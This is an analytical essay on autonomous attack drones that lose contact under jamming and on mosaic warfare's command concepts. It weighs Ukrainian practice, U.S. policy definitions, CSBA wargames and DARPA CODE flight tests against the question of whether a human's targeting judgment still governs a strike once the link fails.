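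Suppose the seeker covers a circle with a radius of 300 metres, and vehicles in the area move at 10 metres per second. If the seeker switches on 30 seconds after the operator's last look, any vehicle that was within 600 metres of the circle's centre could now be inside it. To be sure that none was, the operator would have had to check four times the seeker's area. After five minutes, the radius to check is 3.3 kilometres and the area is 121 times the seeker's. The operator might still be confident on an empty steppe, but hardly on the edge of a town.

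### Three hard cases

In each of these cases, an operator has selected a military truck, and the link fails while the drone is on its way.

A truck that the operator selected as a target drives behind a barn, and the drone's camera loses it. If the software picks up the same truck when it comes out, the weapon is still engaging the operator's target. If the software mistakes another truck for the first, it has in effect selected a new target.

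How often this happens depends on the surroundings as well as on the software. Suppose the software reports a match for the right truck 95 per cent of the time, and for a different truck of the same model 30 per cent of the time. On a busy supply road, the truck that comes out is equally likely to be either. When the software reports a match, the probability that it has the right truck is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.30} = 0.76$$

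so about one strike in four would hit a truck that nobody had selected. If the other truck is also a military one, the commander may not mind. If it is a civilian truck of the same make, the operator's choice has protected nobody. The safest rule is to treat a target that has been out of sight for more than a moment as lost, which also allows a driver who finds a barn in time to escape.

In the next case, the truck stays in view but a cyclist stops beside it. The drone is still attacking the target the operator selected, so a rule about selection does not protect the cyclist. But the operator also judged that the harm to anyone nearby would be acceptable, and that judgment assumed an empty road.

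The directive addresses this, because its definition of an unintended engagement includes unacceptable harm to bystanders. So does Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Ukraine but was never ratified by the United States. It requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. It is unclear to whom this must become apparent when no person can see the target. In practice, the cyclist's safety depends on whether the software can recognise a person from the air and is programmed to turn away. Software that only follows a patch of pixels does neither, yet a drone carrying it could fully satisfy the old 2012 rule.

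In the last case, nothing at the scene changes. The commander learns that friendly soldiers have captured the truck, or that a ceasefire has begun, and orders the drone back, but the order does not reach it. Better cameras or recognition software would not help because the new information exists only at headquarters.

Designers can make a drone's permission to strike expire. If a drone needs 20 seconds to reach a truck, the operator's approval might last 30, after which the drone must break off. This works well for such a short flight, since the operator is unlikely to need to recall the drone in those 30 seconds, but it works badly for a drone that searches for half an hour, because the situation can change before a permission that long expires.

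A recall order is also far smaller than a video stream, so it may get through a link too badly jammed for steering. The capacity formula for a radio link gives a 5-megahertz channel a theoretical limit of about 7,000 bits per second when the jammer is 1,000 times as strong as the signal. A real radio would achieve much less, but a coded recall needs only a few hundred bits. The code has to be secure so that the enemy cannot recall the drones.

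Designers must decide what an attacking drone does when it receives no signal. If it needs continuous permission to proceed, anyone with a strong enough jammer can call off the attack, but if it proceeds unless recalled, the same jammer can block the recall. These are levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level automation scale, where the computer acts only if a human approves (level 5) or unless a human vetoes (level 6). The department's category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons has the same weakness, because it covers weapons whose operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, and an operator whose link is down cannot do that.

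### Ukrainian practice

In Ukraine, an operator usually flies the drone by video, then identifies and marks a target. If jamming then cuts the link, software completes the final approach. Under the American definitions, this is semi-autonomous.

The human role remains large. According to CSIS, it typically takes three to six people to hit a target with one small Ukrainian or Russian drone. They include a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Bondar and Mande write that automated help with target recognition and navigation is routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has fielded a drone that can take a goal and carry out the whole mission alone. They consider Russia's V2U drone the closest, yet later in the same paper they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.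 The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, probably because they differ on how much a drone must do alone to count as fully autonomous.

Bondar's 2025 estimate that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent may overstate the gain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted drones fail to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the operators. So 20 to 40 per cent get through, about twice Bondar's figure for manual control. If their estimate is more accurate, the software still doubles or triples the success rate, but does not multiply it by five.

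Neither estimate measures how often a drone hit something its operator had not chosen. "Reaching the target" normally means the drone got there. Judging the three hard cases requires knowing how many drones lost their targets on the way, how many found them again, and how many found something else. Units at the front have little reason to publish these numbers and often cannot record them when the video link is down.

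### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with small drones that it had hidden in trucks and launched from near the runways. President Zelensky said the SBU used 117 drones. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but two American officials told Reuters that at most 20 were hit, of which about 10 were destroyed.

The SBU also said operators flew the drones, but some lost their signal and then used artificial intelligence to follow a preplanned route, and their warheads went off when they reached the designated target. This is Ukraine's own account of a successful secret operation. The SBU did not say how many drones switched to artificial intelligence or how many of those hit anything.

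The published totals do not give a success rate for autonomy. Forty-one aircraft for 117 drones is 35 per cent, and 20 aircraft is 17 per cent, but several drones may have struck the same aircraft, some may never have taken off, and the totals combine piloted drones with those that had lost their signal.

The operation was also an easy test of the principle, because parked bombers stay in place, few civilians walk across a military airfield, and the flights were short enough that a recall was unlikely. Even so, whether a person selected the targets before the link failed depends on the wording of the order. If a planner had assigned each drone a particular bomber, the planner had already made the selection. If the software could hit any bomber of a given type on the base, the answer depends on whether the parked bombers count as a discrete group, like a particular flight of aircraft, or only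 as a type.

### Fibre-optic control

Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that unwind a thin glass fibre behind them. Video and commands travel through the fibre as light, so radio jammers cannot block them, and the drone emits no radio signal for the enemy to detect. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip over 20 kilometres of fibre takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The camera and the encoder still add their usual delay.

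The operator of a hand-guided drone keeps watching until it hits. If the target is a truck that disappears behind a barn, the operator decides whether the truck that comes out is the same one. The operator can steer away on seeing a cyclist, and headquarters can call off the strike by contacting the operator. The Department of Defense excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, including wire-guided ones, from its directive on autonomous weapons because a person makes every decision the directive was written to protect.

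The fibre limits where the drone can go and what it can carry. A coated fibre a quarter of a millimetre thick weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre, so 20 kilometres weigh about 1.4 kilograms without the spool. A small drone has to lift that weight in place of explosive or battery. The fibre can snag on trees or break, and the enemy can sometimes follow it back towards the launch site. When it breaks, the operator loses the whole link at once, so the drone still needs a lost-link behaviour.

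Fibre also does not reduce the number of people needed, because each drone keeps its own pilot for the whole flight. It suits a commander with few drones and many trained pilots, but not a supervisor with ten vehicles, who needs them to work unattended whether or not the link is up.

### Can a judgment outlast the link?

The main argument for letting software finish an approach is that flying it by hand is often worse for everyone. Bondar estimates that almost six hand-flown drones come down elsewhere with their explosives for each one that reaches its target, while with the software about one comes down elsewhere for every three that reach theirs. Villages near the front may well be safer with fewer armed drones out of control above them.

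For more than a century, armies have also accepted acting on judgments that are slightly out of date. An artillery shell fired at long range spends around a minute in the air, and nobody can recall it or steer it away if a cyclist rides into the target area. A drone that flies its last 20 seconds without a link is out of human control for less time, and it has a camera that could be used to turn it away.

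Bondar and Mande argue that because Russia is learning from its use of autonomous weapons in combat, indefinite caution is a choice with its own risks. They urge American forces to start experimenting in training exercises. Their argument is a good reason to test such weapons, but it offers little guidance on when a commander should trust one near civilians.

The objection is that a judgment made before an outage gets less reliable as the outage goes on, so the comparison with the shell holds only for short outages. Suppose that cars near the target move at 10 metres per second, and that a pedestrian or cyclist arrives at random, on average once every ten minutes.

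| Time since the operator last saw the scene | How far a car could have travelled | Chance that someone has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 m | 2% |
| 1 minute | 600 m | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 3 km | 39% |
| 30 minutes | 18 km | 95% |

After ten seconds, the operator's judgment is nearly as reliable as when it was made. After half an hour, it is almost certainly wrong about who is standing near the truck, even if the truck has not moved. The judgment would go out of date far more slowly in a minefield and far faster in a market town, so no single time limit suits every place.

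A supporter of autonomy can answer that good enough software would notice the cyclist, make a new judgment and break off. This is a reasonable hope for people who are plainly visible. It is weaker for judgments that depend on interpreting what people are doing, such as whether the men around the truck are loading it or surrendering beside it. It fails for the ceasefire, which cameras cannot detect.

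Under the 2012 rule, an operator's target selection remained valid however long the link was down, and the same is true under the 2023 definitions. The time limit comes from the separate duty to keep an engagement within the period and area that the commander intended. This limit hardly matters for a drone 20 seconds from a tank in an open field, but when a drone may search for half an hour, whether a person's judgment still governs the strike depends on it. The commander has to set the limit without knowing when the link will fail or what will happen while it is down.

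## Mosaic warfare's assumption that forces keep working under jamming

Mosaic warfare would have commanders set such limits for dozens of units at once, over links that an enemy is trying to break. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) argue in *Mosaic Warfare* that this can work. They wrote the study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), an American research institute, with DARPA sponsorship. They expect an enemy to contest communications throughout a war and often to block them. Even so, they claim, a force of many small units would decide faster than its opponent if people chose the tasks and software assigned the units. The units would need some reliable exchange of information, but not continuous contact or a link to every other unit.

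### Command that follows the working links

Military planners usually decide who commands whom, then try to build a network to support that arrangement. Clark and colleagues suspect that no affordable network of this kind could survive against a capable enemy. In context-centric command, control and communications (C3), software instead assigns commanders units they can reach over the links that still work.

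1. The commander enters the tasks into a computer, with their place, timing, priority and acceptable risk, and an estimate of the enemy's strength.
2. The software works out which units it can reach. It leaves out those that are too hard to reach or not needed, and keeps the number small enough for one person to manage. The commander chooses which of the rest to make available.
3. Each available unit sends a "bid" that gives its position, abilities and condition, much as a ride-hailing app compares nearby drivers.
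4. The software turns the bids into one or more plans. The commander picks one, or changes the tasks and runs the software again.
5. The units receive their orders and carry them out on their own. If they lose contact, they use their own sensors and a model of the other units to estimate where those units are and what they are doing, so that they stay out of each other's way.
6. A unit reports when it finishes, when it finds that it cannot finish, or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy force.

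Suppose a commander on a ship has 12 drones, and a jammer cuts off five of them. The software would group those five into a separate cell under someone who can still reach them, perhaps a lieutenant on a nearby island. According to the Hudson Institute's summary of a follow-up study, command should go to the qualified person whose post has the most working links. The two cells would exchange data whenever a link opened. Related tasks would stay inside one cell, because two commanders who cannot talk to each other may set conflicting priorities.

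American forces already practice mission command, in which a senior commander states the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it, including when they are cut off. Clark and colleagues worry that a lieutenant without a planning staff would make poor decisions or fall back on tactics the enemy expects. The software is meant to do that staff's work.

The procedure depends on the link mainly in steps 2 to 5, when units bid and receive orders. A unit that loses contact before it can bid has only its old orders. Another may move away, or the enemy may destroy it, while the commander is still choosing. Clark and colleagues accept this, but expect the delay to be much shorter than in conventional planning. The software also has to know which links work. In the concept paper *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*, the American and British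 defence specialists Chan, Santry and Hawkins note that soldiers often do not realise their radios are affected.

### Three wargames against a script

CSBA ran three wargames set around 2035. In the first, players evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government against an attempted overthrow. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking American allies. In the third and hardest, they had to weaken a complex of radars, missiles and aircraft in Tanzania and Kenya, with enemy ships and submarines offshore.

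A Traditional team commanded the force that current American procurement would produce and made its plans much as military staffs do now. A Mosaic team had a force of roughly equal capability, with about $100 billion of future procurement money moved into smaller units. Its command cell set the strategy, and three planning cells each ran a third of the small units through a simplified version of the control software.

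The enemy followed a script and had no live players. A control group ran each team's moves against the script, using a computer model that always gave the same result for the same moves, and decided whether to change the script in response. Each turn represented two to six hours.

| Hypothesis | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders will trust the software's plans | Players quickly accepted most of them | Players could ask for new plans but not write their own |
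| A more complex force will degrade the enemy's decisions | Mosaic units could combine in far more ways | The games had no live enemy to confuse |
| Commanders will run more actions at once | Mosaic teams did so in the second and third games | They had more people to do the planning |
| Commanders will decide faster | Mosaic teams planned faster and more consistently | The Traditional team had no comparable planning tool |
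| Commanders will carry out their strategy better | In the third game, only the Mosaic teams achieved what both sides had set out to do | The technology worked by assumption |

In the third game, both sides wanted to attack across the whole region at once. The Traditional team soon lost ships and aircraft it could not spare, and switched to attacking one thing at a time. The Mosaic teams lost more units, but most were small and unmanned, and the platforms they lost cost less than a third as much as the Traditional team's losses. The Mosaic teams reached their objectives after two of the game's three phases.

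Clark and colleagues describe these weaknesses themselves. They also report that players tended to accept the software's plans "without significant question or analysis", which they attribute to how little the game software showed about each unit. Players concentrated on a single score that ranked the plans, although it did not truly measure what the force could do. Some asked how a plan would work, which the software could not show. The players' quick acceptance is therefore weak evidence that commanders would be right to trust real planning software.

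### What the games treated as solved

Mosaic warfare needs four technologies that do not yet exist in the required form: logistics, communications, machine control and autonomous vehicles. To study the planning, Clark and colleagues assumed that engineers had solved all four problems. They recommend that later studies examine whether the technologies are achievable.

The scenarios lasted less than a month and spanned no more than 300 nautical miles, so large units could mostly supply themselves. Small units counted as expendable once they arrived. Players used a stand-in for machine control, with very simple descriptions of each unit.

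The games included the effects of enemy jamming, but Clark and colleagues assumed that at least one unit in a Mosaic force could periodically receive direction and send back plans and results. That unit would pass messages to its neighbours, which would relay them to the rest. They also assumed that different radios could work together through translation software or an airborne gateway.

Reaching one unit out of many is a modest requirement, but the message still has to travel onward. Suppose it must cross five radio links in a row, and each works 80 per cent of the time. The chance that the message reaches the far end is

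$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

A second, separate route of the same length raises it to 55 per cent. If one jammer affects both routes, the second route adds less.

The published results compare the two forces' complexity, speed and losses, but do not compare light with heavy jamming. The games therefore cannot show how much of the Mosaic advantage would remain as contact became rarer. The games are better evidence about the value of planning software and cheap units than about operations under jamming.

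### Live opponents and real aircraft

*Mosaic Warfare* (Jensen and Paschkewitz, 2019), an article with the same main title as the CSBA study, describes two other wargame series, at Marine Corps University, that came closer to representing a contested link. Paschkewitz managed the CSBA study for DARPA, so the article is not an independent check on it.

In one series of games, players had to delay an enemy force five times their size. Six games used a conventional Marine battalion, and six used a Mosaic force of similar power in which half the systems were unmanned. Live players commanded the enemy. The Mosaic players used drones to find and isolate important enemy systems, and each time the enemy force broke into smaller groups that the Mosaic players could defeat separately.

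The other series was a tournament of 30 one-hour battles for a city, between teams of two to five officers who could jam and deceive each other. Managing more unmanned systems and paying more attention to radio signals tended to overwhelm these small teams. They had to give their main attack extra radio relays to keep it connected. The teams that got the most from the Mosaic force usually included an electronic warfare or communications specialist. Prototype software and the officers' lack of practice may partly explain the overload, but a junior commander in context-centric C3 would have a staff no larger than these teams.

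DARPA has also tested the idea in flight. *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* sets out the aims of its CODE programme, which developed software for existing drones that would tolerate low bandwidth and broken links. Drones that lost contact had previously reverted to their last programmed mission, but CODE let a group of them share what they found and divide up the work.

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human mission commander gave the aircraft objectives and supervised them at first. The testers then cut communications and satellite navigation for extended periods. The aircraft kept to the plan's intent and, while facing simulated air defences, searched for and engaged targets, including some that appeared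 unexpectedly.

In the final demonstration, which DARPA (2019) reported the following spring, six real drones flew with up to 14 virtual ones in four runs. They again carried out mission objectives with communications and satellite navigation cut off. The real drones had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft for which DARPA intended the software, and DARPA scaled the virtual threats to match. The demonstration therefore does not show how the software would cope with real jammers and air defences at full speed and distance.

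CODE supports the claim most directly, because real aircraft kept working as a group without live human direction. The announcements do not give the length of the outages or the number of missed targets and wrong decisions. They also describe "minimal communication" among the aircraft, so the group had probably lost contact with its commander but kept some contact between its members. A jammer close to the group could cut both kinds of contact.

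More recent tests have added less than one might expect. *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026) describes a September 2026 exercise off California in which Navy staff built a mission plan, passed it to an MQ-20 Avenger drone and watched the aircraft carry it out. The exercise covered the handover of orders in step 5, but Ceder reports no jamming. A year earlier, the Navy and Shield AI flew a target drone with software designed for places where satellite navigation and the pilot's link are unreliable.

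*Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* ("US Army manoeuvres with drones and AI did not go to plan"), an October 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, said that drones and servers failed because of heat and wind at Project Convergence, the Army's large technology exercise in California. A control system that has to run on servers near the front can therefore fail with no enemy involved.

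At Combined Resolve, an exercise in Germany in April and May 2026, Ukrainian drone operators on the enemy side eliminated an American armoured brigade, according to Mint's *US and Ukrainian forces went head-to-head in an exercise. Ukraine's drones won*. The brigade had standard electronic-warfare and counter-drone equipment, but an Army official said newer brigades with the latest equipment had done much better. The account does not show how heavily the brigade jammed the drones, and people operated them, so it is weak evidence that one commander could supervise a group of drones through outages, though it is good evidence that cheap drones can defeat expensive vehicles.

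Part of the problem is that most commercial firms could not get access to test space with the conditions their products might face in the field, according to Albon (2025) in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*.

### Five premises

The claim that forces will keep working under jamming depends on five premises. If any one of them is false, the force could fail to work as its commander intends.

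| Premise | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Contact returns often enough | Underground robots; simulated robots that plan their own meetings | Experimental support, but without an enemy jammer |
| Orders stay valid until the next contact | CODE flights | Support for carrying out orders, little on whether they stay right |
| Units can predict each other | Self-driving cars; nineteenth-century officers | Analogies only |
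| A commander can catch up in a short contact | Interruption experiments; the officers' tournament | Experiments on related problems, with mixed results |
| Authority given beforehand is enough | Mission command between people | Untested for software-assigned weapons |

Mosaic warfare's assumption that forces keep working under jamming depends on contact returning often enough. In the CSBA games, planning cells issued new orders every turn, so a force needed contact about once every two to six hours. Each contact also has to last long enough for the commander to clear the backlog that built up since the last one. Robots in DARPA's underground competition could regain contact by driving back into range, but a jammed force may not be able to, because the jammer can move with it.

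Distance makes it harder to keep working under jamming. Critics quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, say that forces in the western Pacific have few ways other than satellites to reach a distant headquarters, and an enemy can jam or destroy satellites. Mosaic forces would also transmit less to hide, so some gaps in communication would be deliberate. These are easier to manage because the commander knows when they will start and can plan when they will end.

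Mosaic warfare assumes that orders stay valid until the next contact. CODE showed that software could pursue a plan and react to some surprises, but whether the plan is still right depends on what the enemy has done since. A warship at 30 knots covers 60 nautical miles in a two-hour turn and 180 in a six-hour turn, more than half the width of the largest area in the CSBA games. A live enemy can jam the link and then move, whereas a scripted one has no reason to time its movements to the outages. Under context-centric C3, a unit should report anything unexpected it meets, but during an outage the report cannot get through, so the order goes uncorrected.

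Units that lose contact can predict each other's behaviour. Clark and colleagues write that ride-sharing applications already use this approach, but the source they cite is a Google patent on self-driving cars that adjust to the predicted behaviour of other vehicles. A self-driving car can see the vehicles around it and continually correct its predictions, whereas a drone that has lost contact may have to predict a partner beyond the range of its sensors.

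Losses make this much harder. Suppose one drone is to jam a radar while another attacks, and the enemy is shooting down 5 per cent of drones a minute. Ten minutes after the jamming drone's last report, the chance that it is still flying is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

and after half an hour it is 21 per cent. A better model of the drone's behaviour does not help, because the missing information is whether it exists. The attacking drone could listen for the jamming signal, and Clark and colleagues do expect units to combine prediction with their own sensors. But mosaic warfare relies on accepting heavy losses of cheap units, and heavy losses are what make silent partners hard to predict.

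In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, Army researchers McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) describe how units might predict one another's decisions. They compare this to Helmuth von Moltke's work in the nineteenth-century Prussian army, which trained interchangeable officers who could anticipate one another without messages. In their fictional story, a major's unit comes under jamming. The major's software predicts that the other units will rank the same plan first, and onboard sensors can confirm this within five to ten minutes. Even in the story, a distant battalion lacks the information to arrive at a more ambitious plan, so another officer has to get a short emergency message through the jamming.

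Chan and colleagues propose only to estimate a silent platoon's position from its last known location and likely movements. This is a reasonable aid for drawing a map, but an attack that depends on two units arriving together needs far more precision.

A commander can catch up in a short contact, but only by reading a summary. If 100 units each send a 500-byte report, the 400,000 bits take about 42 seconds to arrive over the 9,600-bit-per-second line that DARPA used in its 2015 robot competition. At five seconds per report, the commander would need more than eight minutes to read them all, too long for a two-minute contact.

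Summaries of changes have helped people resume interrupted tasks, but a summary is useful only if it is accurate. Chan and colleagues point out that reports need time stamps, because data that arrive out of order can show a unit moving in the wrong direction.

Hurried commanders may act like the wargame players, who saved time by adjusting plans they regarded as "85 percent solutions" rather than building their own. This is useful when the software is right, but a commander with two minutes has little chance to notice that it is working from a mistaken picture. The Hudson Institute summary adds that an enemy could use feints and probes to teach unsupervised software that a bad plan had worked. This could begin before a war, since CNAS (2021), the Center for a New American Security, describes the contest over information and command as continuing through peace and war.

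**Authority given beforehand is enough.** Under context-centric C3, units change commanders, which adds to the difficulties any armed drone has in an outage. Suppose the ship's commander has authorised strikes on missile launchers until noon, while the lieutenant on the island has no authority to order strikes. If jamming moves a drone from the commander's cell to the lieutenant's, someone must already have decided whether the permission moves with it. American policy requires a weapon to stay within limits that match the commander's intent, but here two commanders may have set different limits.

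Wargames can hardly test the assumption that forces keep working under jamming, because a mistaken strike in a game kills nobody and the player who approves it risks nothing. The CODE flights used simulated defences. Long submarine patrols are a better precedent for acting on old orders, but a submarine has a captain and crew on board who can reconsider those orders.

### The dispute over degraded command networks

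Advocates of mosaic warfare reply in part that the alternative would do worse. The Pentagon's main programme for linking the services' sensors, commanders and weapons is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). In *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, Clark and Patt argue that a fixed network serving a fixed hierarchy would fail against an opponent such as China. A distant headquarters has to choose several steps ahead in case it loses contact, whereas an officer in the field can wait and decide with better information. Clark and Patt would therefore make mission command the normal method rather than the fallback.

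Their comparison is persuasive up to a point. An officer who can reach five drones can direct them better than a general who can reach none. In *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023), Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security says the military should take it "as a given" that communications will fail in places. But a force could do better under jamming than one under central control and still lose.

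*Art and Science of JADC2 Conceptualization from a Navy Perspective* (Nissen and Gallup, 2022) compared, on paper, the same joint force with and without satellite communications. The force consisted of a carrier group, other warships, an Air Force wing and a Marine force. Losing satellites hurt tactical operations within a single service less than operations that integrated the services, so local command held up better, as Clark and Patt would expect. However, the result is a problem for mosaic warfare, which gets much of its strength from unusual combinations across a wide force, because outages remove the distant combinations first.

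The loss can be large by the measure CSBA used in its games, which counts the ways to combine sensors, command posts and weapons. A force with 12 sensors, three command posts and 12 weapons has

$$12 \times 3 \times 12 = 432$$

possible combinations. If jamming splits it into three equal cells that cannot exchange anything, each cell has 4 × 1 × 4 = 16 combinations, or 48 in all. A split into $k$ equal cells divides the number of combinations by $k^2$. The CSBA games already included one split, because each planning cell had a third of the small units, and the Mosaic force packages were still much more complex than the Traditional ones. A second three-way split would cost another factor of nine.

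Advocates also say the approach already works. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* presents Ukraine's distributed drones, linking software and delegated initiative as mosaic principles in use. But a single Ukrainian drone strike typically takes several people, while mosaic warfare needs one commander to direct many units. In the third CSBA game, the Traditional team narrowed the gap in the number of simultaneous actions once its returning players assumed that crewed units would act on their own initiative. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from mission command itself, which needs no new software. The team's gain did not last, because it had to plan in more detail as its losses grew.

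It is less clear whether American forces are ready to work this way. Nissen and Gallup expect that people understand mission command fairly well, but could not tell how often or how persistently units practise it.

The critics' main concern is dependence. *A Solution Desperately Seeking Problems*, an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, raises the questions of what happens if or when JADC2 fails and how reliance on it would change military thinking. The article is about the central network, but the same questions apply to the lieutenant whose software replaces a planning staff. If jamming, heat or a damaged server stops the software, the lieutenant has more units to manage than an unaided officer would and no staff to help.

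McGiffin (2024) argues in *Mission (Command) Complete* that commanders historically delegated because they were too far away to see and decide in time. AI that collects and analyses information quickly removes much of that reason, so senior commanders may keep more decisions for themselves while the network works. Their subordinates would then get little practice at the decisions they must make when it fails. Nissen and Gallup recommend that commanders and units rehearse for long periods with fewer reports and less frequent orders, because many commanders and units are used only to a 24-hour routine.
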